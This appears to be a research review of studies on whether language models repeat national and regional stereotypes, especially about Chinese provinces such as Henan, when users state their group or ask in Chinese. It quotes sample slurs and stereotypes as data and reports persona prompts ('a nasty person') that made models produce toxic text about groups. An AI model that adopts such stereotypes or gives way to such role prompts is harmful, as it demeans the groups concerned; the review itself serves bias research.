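All seven models leaned slightly towards the user's country on balance, but the lean was statistically significant only for the largest Qwen model. The researchers also compared each student who named a country with the student who named none. Both Qwen models were significantly gentler on the accused country when the student came from there, with indices of 0.16 and 0.18. No model became significantly harsher when the student came from the victim country.

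The shifts away from the user's country are more relevant to the hypothesis. In MiniMax-M2.7, nearly a quarter of the pairs shifted against the student's own country. Much of this is probably noise, though some of it could come from the model repeating, for example, Chinese criticism of China to a Chinese student. Changing a few words in a prompt often changes a long answer, and some of those changes will favour one country by accident. Answers to a student who stated a nationality and to one who didn't differed about as much as answers to students from opposing countries. The published figures also pool all the countries, so they can't show whether one nationality received more criticism than another.

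When a user names a country, a model's answer often changes, but rarely in a consistent direction. This result concerns legal arguments about violence between states. A model could be even-handed about a border war and still repeat a joke about how people from those two countries behave as fact.

### A stated country or a native language

A user can reveal membership without stating it, as the child with the 360 watch did by asking in Chinese. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested the effect of language separately from that of stated membership in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were given ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or report a relative, each ending with "What should I do?"

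The prompts came in four versions, in English and in the user's native language, each with and without a sentence such as "I am from India". With ten countries, this gave 840 answers. Two other models scored each answer from 1 (the advice puts the family or community first) to 5 (it puts the individual first).

Naming a country moved the advice towards the community in all three models. Cohen's $d$ measures this effect as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Compared with the plain English version, naming the country in English gave a $d$ of −1.21 for Gemini, −0.61 for GPT-5.4 and −0.55 for Claude. Switching to the native language without naming a country gave −0.75, −0.32 and −0.39. The stated country had the stronger effect in each model, as in *BIPOLAR*. Jeripity Venkata warns that these comparisons partly mix the effects of country and condition,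 because the plain English version served only as the American baseline.

A cleaner comparison keeps the stated country and changes only the language. In the native language, Claude's advice moved a further 0.14 points towards the community, while Gemini's moved 0.14 points towards the individual. GPT-5.4's moved 0.09 points towards the individual, which was not significant. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country. That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-5.4's shift was two thirds the size of Gemini's. The $p$-values for Claude and Gemini, 0.017 and 0.034, are also only modest evidence given that three models were tested.

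This evidence concerns the values reflected in a model's advice, not a nation's character. If an Indian user receives more family-minded advice, the model has adjusted to values it associates with India, and Jeripity Venkata argues that it didn't adjust enough. The advice was more individualist than the values people reported in the World Values Survey, by 0.76 points on average and by 0.82 points for India.

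Japan was the one country where the models gave more group-minded advice than the survey would predict, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata takes this as a sign that models have learned an outdated stereotype of Japanese people as obedient and group-oriented. If so, a stereotype about the user's nation is shaping serious answers, which is a small version of the failure we are looking for. But Japan has the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so even a model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice could look too group-minded there.

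Other work on values finds similar effects but doesn't establish their cause. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), models' survey answers moved away from Americans' answers when the questions were in Chinese, when the researchers told the models that they were from China, and when a Chinese company had made the model. According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a country's name can move answers towards the attitudes people there report or towards what others say about the country. The name would bring in mockery only in the second case.

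### Users who name another kind of group

The clearest evidence that users can bring a stereotype into a model's answer by saying they belong to a group comes from research on autism. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 12 common stereotypes of autistic people and built everyday dilemmas around them. In one, tired users ask whether to join their colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Six chat models, including the Chinese models Qwen-3 235B and DeepSeek-V3, produced 345,000 answers.

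The researchers first had users state a stereotyped trait directly, such as having poor social skills, or its opposite, to see how a model's advice changed. Then they had users say only that they were autistic. If the advice changed as it had for the stereotyped trait, the model was treating autistic users as though they fitted the stereotype.

Four of the 12 stereotypes affected the advice of most of the models, which more often told autistic users to skip social events, avoid confrontations, stay away from new experiences and not pursue a romance. The other eight didn't have such a widespread effect, so the models weren't simply repeating everything people say about autism.

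Some of the 11 autistic people the researchers interviewed found the cautious advice supportive, while others found it infantilizing. The advice has little in common with mockery, and the stereotypes came from studies of the press, the media and non-autistic students, not from autistic people's jokes. Still, one sentence from the user was enough to make a stereotype of their group affect a practical recommendation.

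Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, found something similar in answers to people in distress. They took social media posts that didn't mention the writer's identity and added "I'm" and an identity to the start of each. Nine identities were marginalized ones, such as gay, Black, Muslim or immigrant. They compared these with four majority identities, with "student" and "teacher", and with the unchanged posts.

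Several of the six models attributed the writer's distress to hardship connected with their identity more often when that identity was marginalized, though nothing in the posts supported this. The comparison with students and teachers shows that the effect didn't come from adding just any personal detail. Goel and colleagues point out that the assumptions often appeared in otherwise warm and supportive answers.

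An audit that measures only sentiment or toxicity would miss a polite stereotype of this kind. It would count a sympathetic answer as good even if the answer told a user from Henan that their trouble at work must come from people's distrust of Henan. The toxicity filters in the Chinese corpora also miss such stereotypes.

These two studies support the fourth link in a general form. Even chat models can shift their answers toward a stereotype when a user says they belong to a group. The studies don't show that the stereotype came from members' own jokes, or that a model would state it as a fact about the group if the user asked.

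When users ask about their own group, they often express an opinion as well as their membership. "Why are we so bad at queuing?" does both, and the user may be half joking. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that stated identity and stated opinion work separately. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 were the most easily swayed by a stated political identity but resisted a stated opinion, while Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B showed the opposite pattern. If the same is true of jokes about nations, an audit that only adds "I'm Chinese" to neutral questions could pass a model that readily agrees when a Chinese user writes "We are hopeless, aren't we?"

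## What Chinese models and search engines say about Chinese groups

When someone types "Why are Henan people so" into Baidu, China's largest search engine, it suggests ways to finish the question based on what other people have searched for. A language model can finish the same question based on what it learned in training. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (Liu, Bono and Pierri, 2024) compares the two for 240 groups in Chinese society.

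The study tested Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen in versions that both companies have since replaced, so the results describe older models. It is still useful because it also tested whether each model would agree with the finished sentences as claims.

### Finishing the question

The researchers used three questions, each in two Chinese word orders.

| English | "Why" first | Group first |
|---|---|---|
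| Why are [group] so … | 为什么[group]这么… | [group]为什么这么… |
| Why are [group] always so … | 为什么[group]总是这么… | [group]为什么总是这么… |
| Why are all [group] so … | 为什么所有的[group]都这么… | [group]为什么都这么… |

In June 2024 they entered all six for every group into Baidu as an anonymous user. They told Ernie and Qwen to act as sentence-completion assistants and give ten endings each time. This came to 1,440 queries per system.

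Baidu returned 12,149 suggestions, but the researchers discarded 8,803 (about 72%) because they changed the question or left out the group. For "Why are pansexuals so", for example, Baidu suggested "What does pansexuality mean?" That left 3,346 suggestions, or about 14 per group, so one more or one fewer insult changes a group's result by about seven percentage points. The models nearly always gave usable answers. Qwen failed to do so for nine queries and Ernie for 14, all of them versions of "Why are all …".

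A classifier from Alibaba then labelled each ending positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over the groups, 36% of Baidu's endings were negative, 33% of Qwen's and 11% of Ernie's. The researchers read the endings labelled negative and judged most of them offensive or potentially harmful, such as "perverted" for gay people. A few were false alarms, such as "gloomy" for middle-school students.

The wording of the questions makes negative endings more likely. People ask why a group is "so" something when a trait stands out to them, and adding "always" makes the question sound like a complaint. A model that has to produce ten endings may also run out of obvious compliments and produce insults. A neutral question, such as what people from Henan are like, would probably produce fewer negative answers.

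But the wording can't explain the difference between the two models, because both received the same questions. Ernie gave a neutral or positive ending about nine times in ten. Baidu may have filtered its training text more strictly or trained Ernie harder to be polite, but we can't tell which from the study.

### The same sentences as claims

The researchers next turned 18,822 completed questions into statements, so that "Why are kids so naughty?" became "Kids are so naughty." They asked both models to respond to each statement with only "agree" or "disagree". The table gives "agree" answers as a share of all "agree" and "disagree" answers.

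| Source of the statements | Ernie agreed | Qwen agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 19.24% | 31.57% |
| Ernie | 37.6% | 45.09% |
| Qwen | 15.16% | 21.02% |

Qwen rejected nearly four fifths of the statements made from its own endings, so a model that completes a sentence does not necessarily endorse the resulting claim. Both models agreed most often with the statements from Ernie, which also produced the fewest negative endings. This suggests that they rejected many of the other statements for being rude.

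Agreement with negative views was even rarer, below 3% for Ernie and between 2% and 6% for Qwen. Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether these are percentages of the negative statements or of all statements. If they are percentages of all statements, the models agreed with a noticeably higher percentage of the negative ones.

This is evidence against the last link in the chain, at least for these two models. They could supply an insult when asked to finish a sentence, but usually refused to endorse it as a claim. The test was artificial, though, because the models had to answer in one word and couldn't say "some people say so" or "there is some truth in it".

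It also leaves out the most important case, where the user's question assumes the stereotype is true. A model might disagree with "Henan people are dishonest" but still answer "Why are we Henan people so dishonest?" with a paragraph about poverty and hard times, which accepts the claim without stating it.

One stray answer in the study shows how this could happen. Given the unfinished question "Why are people from wealthy families so …", a model generated the explanation that such people have better schooling, more connections and more opportunities, without first naming a trait to explain.

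### What the overlap with Baidu can show

Baidu's suggestions included 26.52% of Ernie's endings and 27.81% of Qwen's. Because Baidu's suggestions come from people's searches, the researchers treated them as a record of popular stereotypes. They checked 100 of the shared endings by hand and judged all of them to be stereotypes. Not all were hostile. Qwen described Russians as heavy drinkers, and Ernie described people of Japanese descent as polite.

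The overlap fits the idea that people's online talk shaped both the search suggestions and the models. But some overlap would occur anyway, because a limited number of common adjectives fit after "so". Baidu's suggestions for different groups also shared many words, especially when the groups were of the same kind. The researchers report no comparison across groups, such as Qwen's endings for people from Henan against Baidu's for the Shanghainese, to measure how much of the overlap is specific to a group.

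Another result makes a simple common source less likely. Baidu and Qwen produced similar amounts of negative content, but often about different groups. The share of negative content for each group had a correlation of only 0.28 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Ernie was much less negative than Baidu, but its correlation with Baidu was higher, at 0.47. Baidu makes Ernie, and a published description of Ernie's training text includes search data, so a direct connection is possible. But Ernie shared slightly fewer endings with Baidu than Qwen did.

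Search suggestions also don't show who typed the question. Someone who asks Baidu why Henan people are so dishonest could be an outsider with a grudge, a student from Henan looking for a rebuttal, or a reader who just saw the manhole joke and wants to know its origin. So even if a model's answers matched Baidu's suggestions perfectly, that wouldn't show that the model learned the stereotype from the group's jokes about itself.

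### Models told to play a nasty person

Ernie's and Qwen's politeness depended partly on the role that the researchers gave them. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a later study, tested four chat models on the same 240 groups: DeepSeek-V3, Tencent's Hunyuan, and newer versions of Ernie and Qwen. The researchers told each model to imitate various characters, mostly taken from earlier Western research, including Julius Caesar, Steve Jobs, "a good person" and "a nasty person". They then gave it requests ranging from "say something good about" to "say something toxic about" each group. The study produced over 1.4 million texts.

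The researchers compared each model's toxicity scores when it played a character with its scores when it did not. When Qwen played "a hateful person" and received the "toxic" request, its typical score was about 9.4 times as high. Ernie's score rose more than 40-fold when it played "a dreadful person" and had to say something good about a group, but it started close to zero, so the ratio makes the increase look more alarming than it is. Hunyuan's scores changed very little, with typical ratios of 1 to 1.3.

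With the "nasty person" character, Qwen scored 0.72 for a text about rural people, and Ernie scored 0.60 for one about people from Liaoning, a north-eastern province. So the models can still produce insults about Chinese groups after post-training, which supports part of the third link. But an insult written in character, like a joke written on request, is not an assertion.

The answers without a character are more relevant. Asked about people from wealthy families, the nasty version of Qwen called rich kids lazy and stupid, which scored 0.78 for toxicity. The ordinary version replied that some of them may lack drive because they grew up with plenty. That answer scored 0.09, although it makes a milder version of the same claim. The two prompts may have differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it shows that a polite answer can repeat a stereotype and score low enough on toxicity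 to count as harmless.

All four models also refused requests about sexual orientation, race, disease or disability more often than requests about people from a region. Developers may have concentrated on groups that appear in most discussions of discrimination. If so, the models are more likely to repeat jokes about provinces.

Liu and colleagues also report that refusals became rarer when they repeated a request up to ten times. Qwen's rate fell from about 30% to below 20%, and Hunyuan's from about 50% to just over 30%. They suggest that the safeguards may be unstable, but the models had no memory of earlier requests, so repetition couldn't have weakened the safeguards. The rates would fall like this if the researchers counted only the requests that a model had refused every time so far, because that number can't rise.

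### How models from 2026 rate the provinces

None of these researchers has repeated the "Why are …" test on the latest models. The best recent evidence on regional stereotypes comes from *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three Chinese and three American models on all 34 of China's provincial-level regions.

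They drew on the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that people judge groups mainly on warmth and competence. For warmth, each model rated a region's residents on friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring; for competence, on capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition. The prompt asked for the model's "default impression" on a scale from 1 (fits very weakly) to 5 (fits very strongly), without an explanation.

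Most of the models tended to score a region lower on competence if they scored it high on warmth. For example, the models nearly always rated people from the three north-eastern provinces (Liaoning, Jilin and Heilongjiang) as more sociable than average, but usually as slightly less capable. Chinese television comedy portrays north-easterners similarly, as good company but seldom in charge of a business.

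All six models rated people from Henan lowest, or tied for lowest, for trustworthiness, but above average for diligence. The table shows these ratings alongside results from two of the study's decision tests, with averages for all 34 regions in brackets.

| Model | Trustworthiness | Diligence | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen as likelier to do low-prestige work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 3.50 (3.99) | 4.50 (4.01) | 25% | 97% |
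| GLM-5.2 | 3.00 (3.72) | 4.65 (4.17) | 24% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.00 (3.53) | 4.00 (3.85) | 21% | 100% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 3.00 (3.74) | 4.50 (3.96) | 6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.00 (3.65) | 4.50 (4.02) | 6% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.00 (3.51) | 4.20 (3.71) | 0% | 97% |

The ratings are mild, but the choices look much harsher. A rating of 3 means that "trustworthy" fits the impression moderately well, so no model described people from Henan as dishonest.

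### From ratings to choices

For the choices, Di and colleagues described two people who were identical except for their home region and made the model pick one. Nine tasks covered education, work and personal relationships. In the trust task, the model had to put one of the two in charge of an important matter. A region's score is the share of its comparisons that it won:

$$S_r = \frac{1}{66}\sum_{r' \neq r}\sum_{o=1}^{2} y(r, r', o)$$

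Here $r$ is the region, $r'$ is each of the other 33 regions in turn, $o$ is the order in which the prompt named the two regions, and $y$ is 1 if the model picked the person from $r$ and 0 otherwise.

These scores measure how consistently a model chooses one region over another, but not how strongly it favours that region. If a model always followed one fixed ranking of the 34 regions, the top region would score 1 and the bottom region 0. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores spread around their average, would be 0.30, even if the model rated neighbouring regions almost equally. The actual standard deviations ran from 0.21 to 0.30. Claude Sonnet 5's score of zero for Henan could therefore reflect a slight but steady lean against people from there rather than strong distrust, because the prompt didn't allow the model to answer that the two were equally trustworthy.

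The results for low-prestige jobs are also weaker evidence of prejudice than they seem. The model had to choose which person was more likely to have a job such as construction worker or courier. Henan is a very populous province that many people leave to find work, so a model could pick the person from Henan because of migration patterns. No similar fact would justify distrusting a candidate whose record is identical to the other's.

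Wealth could explain some of the distrust. Regions with higher incomes generally did better in the tasks about relationships, with an average correlation of 0.72, and incomes in Henan are low. Some models' scores may also reflect the order in which official lists name the provinces. When the task was to choose a project partner, Qwen's scores largely followed that order, from 0.97 for Beijing at the top to 0.03 for Taiwan at the bottom. DeepSeek's scores declined similarly.

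Neither explanation fully accounts for Henan. It is sixteenth of the 34 on the list, so list order alone would give it a score of about 0.5. Jiangxi is two places before it and Hunan two places after, and their incomes are only 14% and 19% higher, respectively. Yet all six models chose people from both provinces more often than people from Henan in the trust task. For Henan, the low rating for trustworthiness does seem to carry over into decisions.

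This pattern doesn't hold for every region. All six models rated people from Tibet as more trustworthy than average, but in the trust task they picked the person from Tibet only 15% to 42% of the time. The high ratings may reflect a tendency to describe the group politely, or a romantic stereotype of honest mountain people that doesn't carry over to choosing who to put in charge. An audit based only on ratings would have missed the disadvantage.

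Distrust of Henan appears in both Chinese and American models, as we would expect if they had absorbed the point of the manhole joke. This is fairly good evidence for the third link, that training leaves a stereotype in the model. It doesn't show where the stereotype came from, because a model could have learned to connect the province with dishonesty from outsiders' insults, earnest complaints, news reports about discrimination or Henan people's own jokes.

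We also don't know how these models would answer someone from Henan, because neither Di's study nor the two by Liu's team varied whether the person asking belonged to the group. Liu and colleagues compared "we" and "they" for the same 240 groups, but they changed only the model's sentence and kept the user the same.

### When the model can choose the place

Older models seemed to show less regional stereotyping when they wrote freely. For *Exploring the occupational biases and stereotypes of Chinese large language models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had five Chinese models from 2023 and 2024 write short profiles of imaginary people. Each prompt gave a surname and one of 12 occupations, such as nurse, chef or professor, and the model supplied the gender, age, education and place of origin.

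In the 16,200 profiles, occupation was clearly related to gender, age and education, but not to region (all correlations with region were between −0.03 and 0). Many profiles also left the place vague, using phrases such as "a certain province", which Di's forced choices didn't allow. Chatbots in ordinary use can usually avoid comparing provinces, so the forced choices probably exaggerate how often users would see the stereotype.

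But the finding of no link between region and occupation is weak. Jiang and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures whether one number rises or falls steadily with another. To use it, they had to assign numbers to regions, which have no natural order. Depending on the numbering, the correlation could stay near zero even if every chef in the profiles came from Henan.

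## What changes with the language of the question, and at which stage of training

If Chinese people's jokes about themselves drove a model's answers, the model should be harsher about Chinese people when asked in Chinese than when asked in English, because Chinese text contains far more of those jokes. The same should be true of the French in French and of Koreans in Korean.

This prediction is easy to test by translating a question and comparing the answers, but the test has two weaknesses. First, Chinese text also contains school essays, advertisements and official statements of pride, so a kinder answer in Chinese would show only that other text outweighs the jokes, not that the jokes have no effect. Second, a model may carry what it learns in one language into another, which *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues,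 2025) calls "stereotype leakage". If jokes written in Chinese also made a model's English answers harsher, comparing the two languages could miss their influence.

No known study has made this comparison for jokes that a people tell about themselves. The closest evidence concerns universities, cities and conflicts between countries.

### Higher marks in the local language

In one example from *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 out of 10 in English and 10 out of 10 in Chinese. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet advise imaginary clients who were choosing among three places to study, live or travel, such as Harvard, Kyoto University and Tsinghua. The model had to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of each option and then score it out of 10. Each place was compared with the same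 two alternatives in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and German.

The models tended to score a place higher in the language spoken there. This wasn't just because they gave higher scores to everything in some languages, since the pattern remained after the researchers subtracted each language's average. They also calculated a simple gap for each country:

$$D = \mu_{\text{local}} - \mu_{\text{all}}$$

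Here $\mu_{\text{local}}$ is the country's average score in its own language, and $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is its average over all six languages. For China, the gap between the two was 0.68 for GPT-3.5, 0.52 for GPT-4 and 0.47 for Claude. Because the overall average includes the Chinese answers, the difference between Chinese and the other five languages should be about a fifth larger. GPT-4 had almost no gap for the United States (0.01) or Britain (−0.03).

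When the researchers asked for scores without step-by-step reasoning, China's gap fell to 0.19 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for Claude, and was 0.54 for GPT-4. All three models still favoured China when asked in Chinese.

That is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but rating Tsinghua highly is not the same as praising Chinese people. Someone who mocks their compatriots' table manners may still want to study there. Part of the gap could also be sensible advice, since a student who writes in Chinese is probably better able to follow lectures in Beijing than one who writes in German.

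### Historical disputes

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, found much less difference between languages. They collected 109 historical events, each involving two countries from among the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. They gave four models a neutral description of each event and a statement of each country's view, and asked them to choose which view was correct or to answer that both were equally correct or both wrong. The researchers used Google Translate to put the English prompts into Chinese, Russian and French, and reported "only marginal differences" between the languages.

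Of the 109 events, 62 involved China. The following counts show in how many events a model chose China's view, calculated from the percentages the paper gives for each pair of countries.

| Model | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 30 |
| GigaChat-Max | 23 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 13 |

No model chose China's view less often in Chinese than in English. The largest change was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about disputes between China and the United States, where it chose China's view in 3 of 14 events in English and 6 in Chinese. But on the same disputes, Qwen chose the United States' view more often in Chinese, going from 4 events in English to 7. With so few events, a handful of changed answers can create an apparent pattern, so the researchers' description seems fair.

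They also told the models to answer as a "Chinese patriot". In English, all four models chose China's view in at least 13 of the 14 disputes with the United States. Asking in Chinese had a much smaller effect, so the models didn't treat everyone who wrote in Chinese as a patriot. Language was also the weaker cue in the experiments where users stated their nationality.

### Seven models before and after post-training

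The language comparisons so far involved only chat models, so they can't show whether a bias came from pretraining or post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and chat versions of seven models in English, French and Chinese. Three came from Western companies (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and four from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4).

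The researchers wrote 79 scenarios about conflicts between two countries and filled in the country names from 28 pairs. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. One government blames a navigation error, while the other says the intrusion was deliberate. The researchers varied which country was the aggressor, so that a model's answers couldn't favour one country just because that country was always the victim.

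The researchers asked models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should pick China for the first question and its opponent for the second, whereas one that picks China both times may just be reacting to the name. The main analysis used the 31 scenarios where answers reversed as expected in at least 70% of model-language combinations.

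The two countries were labelled A and B. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave each letter as its next token and calculated the log-odds:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{China}) - \log P(\text{opponent})$$

A value of 0 means the model favours neither country. A value of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The researchers averaged the results for both orders of the names so that a tendency to answer A would cancel out.

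In English, the base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which was not significantly different from 0. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Because the base version started slightly below even odds, this was about a 21-fold increase. The paper calls it an 18-fold shift, but that figure is the chat version's odds, not the increase from the base version.

The strength of this preference depended on the other country. The Qwen chat model favoured China most strongly against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34), but only slightly against Indonesia (+0.78). When the researchers used invented countries, it favoured "Zhaodong", a Chinese-sounding name, and disfavoured "Bretherland", an English-sounding one. The preference therefore didn't depend on information about what a real country had done.

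None of the other models moved as far towards China. GLM's score rose by 1.36 and Baichuan's by 0.42, but both chat versions ended close to neutral. Yi moved slightly away from China, and the three Western models moved away by between 0.72 and 2.04. In six of the seven families, the direction of the shift matched the maker's country or region. That count isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.125$), but the result of a test that took the size of the shifts into account was ($p = 0.032$).

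### The same conflicts in Chinese

The next table shows how much each model's score changed when Bladon and Bent used Chinese instead of English. Positive changes favour China.

| Model | Chat version's score in English | Change in Chinese, base | Change in Chinese, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −2.77 | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Llama 3 | −0.96 | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.01 | +0.13 | +0.61 |
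| Qwen 2.5 | +2.91 | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.17 | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.72 | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| GLM 4 | −0.10 | +0.81 | +0.25 |

Five of the seven chat models favoured China more when asked in Chinese, but a split at least this uneven would often happen by chance ($p = 0.45$). The researchers also found no significant difference between the shifts in the chat models and those in the base models ($p = 0.66$). Qwen's chat model became less favourable to China, falling from +2.91 to +1.92. Bladon and Bent suggest that its preference was already too strong for Chinese to increase it, which could explain the lack of a rise but doesn't account for the drop.

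The base models are more useful for testing the hypothesis because they should reflect the pretraining text most directly. All seven favoured China at least slightly more in Chinese. If the language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction only about 1.6% of the time. Bladon and Bent don't report this test, and it makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because most of the shifts are small and Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either A or B. The researchers also suspect GLM's base model had already received some post-training. Still, none of the base models became harsher towards China in Chinese, although the hypothesis predicts that they would.

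Asking in French had a similar effect. Six of the seven chat models favoured France more when asked in French than in English. Mistral, the only French model, changed the most, from −1.46 to +0.45.

In another test on two chat models, the researchers wrote the scenario in one language and the question in the other. The scenario's language accounted for nearly all the change in Mistral, but both languages mattered for Qwen. A one-line question about Chinese people has no scenario, so the effect of its language could be quite different.

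### How much post-training explains

The paper's title goes further than the evidence in blaming the humans rather than the data. Post-training also uses data, and the companies don't publish enough about it to show whether the example answers, the ratings or the safety training caused the shifts. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this and add that a company could have changed its model's answers about China by accident while trying to make the model more helpful or less likely to refuse.

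They also can't rule out that the base models were already biased. A base model may have a preference that shows up only after post-training teaches it to answer multiple-choice questions. Qwen is their best evidence against this explanation, because its base version gave nearly all its probability to the two answer letters and was still neutral. But a model can answer in the right format without revealing everything it learned from its training text.

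The researchers tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. They also used Claude rather than professional translators to translate the scenarios, so awkward or unusual phrasing could have affected the answers in Chinese and French.

When the researchers let the chat models explain themselves before choosing, Qwen's preference for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84. Its actual choices barely favoured China, because it tended to pick B whichever country that was. In the same kind of scenario, it called China's action more justified when China was B and defended Indonesia when Indonesia was B. A strong preference in the probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee a consistent bias in the answers people read.

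### A country's conduct and its people's character

As in the earlier experiments on war and international law, a model's view of a country's conduct doesn't help much in predicting how it would describe the people who live there. People who feel secure in their loyalty to a country may even find it easier to mock their own group, since they don't expect readers in that group to doubt their loyalty.

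The two subjects also appear in different kinds of text. Newspapers, ministry statements and textbooks cover airspace violations, usually from their own government's side. Jokes about queues and buffets are more common on forums. Bladon and Bent's Chinese scenarios imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Under the mixture formula from the discussion of training, that style should give more weight to news reports and less to forum jokes, so their experiment is a poor test of how a model answers a casual question about Chinese people.

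The form of the question matters too. When a question is about a conflict between two states, favouring one means disfavouring the other, and companies have commercial and political reasons to care which one their models favour. "Are Chinese people honest?" doesn't mention an opponent, and a model could answer it with flattery, an insult or a sensible objection.

These results still weaken one assumption behind the hypothesis. If post-training can change a model's attitude to a country this much, we can't predict what a chat model will say about a people just by counting the jokes in its pretraining text.

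### Stereotypes written down by local speakers

To test descriptions of people, researchers need to know which stereotypes people in a given place recognize. For *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025), 43 native or fluent speakers of 16 languages wrote down as many stereotypes as they could think of from places where they had lived and spoken the language. They translated each one into English and then into the other languages, and marked where people would recognize it. They collected 304 stereotypes covering 37 regions. One is "Boys like blue", which they paired with "Girls like blue" so that researchers could compare how a model treats the two.

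SHADES records which group a stereotype describes and where people recognize it, but not whether people hold it about their own group. A researcher could select stereotypes about Chinese people that people in China recognize, but the selection would still mix beliefs Chinese people hold about themselves, insults they have heard from foreigners and jokes they tell about themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues tested base models by comparing the probability of a stereotype with that of its paired sentence:

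$$b = \frac{1}{|S|}\log P(S \mid B) - \frac{1}{|C|}\log P(C \mid B)$$

$B$ is the opening that both sentences share, if any. $S$ is the rest of the stereotype, $C$ is the rest of the other sentence, and $|S|$ and $|C|$ are their lengths in tokens. A positive score means the model assigns the stereotype a higher likelihood. The published comparison of Chinese and English covers only gender stereotypes. The largest Qwen2 model had the highest average score, 0.43, for stereotypes about women in Chinese. One Llama 3 model scored −0.11 for stereotypes about men in Chinese, so asking in Chinese didn't always produce stronger stereotypes.

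The researchers also asked chat models whether they agreed with the stereotypes and, separately, whether they disagreed. Bloomz often answered no to both questions, so one-word answers can be poor evidence of what a model will say. Requests for essays or further information were more revealing, because some stereotypes prompted the models to add more of their own. This happened particularly with stereotypes about nationalities and those that weren't clearly negative, and a mild joke about a nation fits both descriptions.

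### Why one comparison isn't enough

A score based on two sentences can point in the wrong direction. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave both "are good at math" and "are bad at math" a higher probability after "Girls" than after "Boys". Comparing only the probabilities of "are good at math" would suggest that the model associates girls with being good at maths.

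The researchers resolve this by subtracting one difference from the other. For "good at math", the score for boys minus the score for girls was −0.33, and for "bad at math" it was −0.48. Then

$$-0.33 - (-0.48) = +0.15$$

so the model associated boys slightly more with being good at maths than with being bad at it, relative to girls. When the team checked stereotypes from SHADES in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, the simpler comparison contradicted itself in this way for 17% to 30% of them, depending on the model and language. A study of self-mockery could make the same mistake. A model that found "Chinese people are dishonest" more likely in Chinese might also find "Chinese people are honest" more likely, simply because people mention Chinese people more often in Chinese.

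The team then measured how strongly each model linked a group to one of two opposite attributes. For stereotypes about people from particular regions, many of the models showed weaker links in Chinese, Spanish and Russian than in English. This doesn't fit the idea that models always become more prejudiced when used in a language other than English. However, the measure ignores direction, so a strong link could be to the stereotype or to its opposite. The results also combine stereotypes about people from many places, so they don't show how the models described Chinese people in Chinese.

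The team also did not find that chat models were consistently less biased than base models. In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) likewise found that chat models still showed gender stereotypes in 30 European languages, and that larger models encoded them more strongly. So post-training can reverse a model's preference between countries without removing the stereotypes the model learned earlier.

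Pretraining on several languages may weaken some stereotypes. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) compared small models trained from scratch on the same number of tokens. Models trained on several European languages were less biased than those trained on one. Most current chatbots are trained on many languages, so jokes in one language may affect them less than they would affect a model trained only on that language.

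### Stereotypes of regions in one's own country

To collect stereotypes for *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) gave Google's PaLM 2 examples of a group paired with an attribute and had it produce more in 20 languages. For each pair, three people who lived in the relevant country and used the language decided whether it was a stereotype there. The collection has 25,861 stereotypes from 23 countries, but none in Chinese.

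The collection does include many stereotypes about regions within the judges' own countries. Italian judges recognized one linking people from Lucania, in the south, with the mafia, and French judges recognized one that Corsicans are warlike. These resemble Chinese jokes about Henan, but an Italian judge may come from Milan and know the stereotype about Lucanians only as an outsider. The collection doesn't record whether people from Lucania joke about the mafia themselves.

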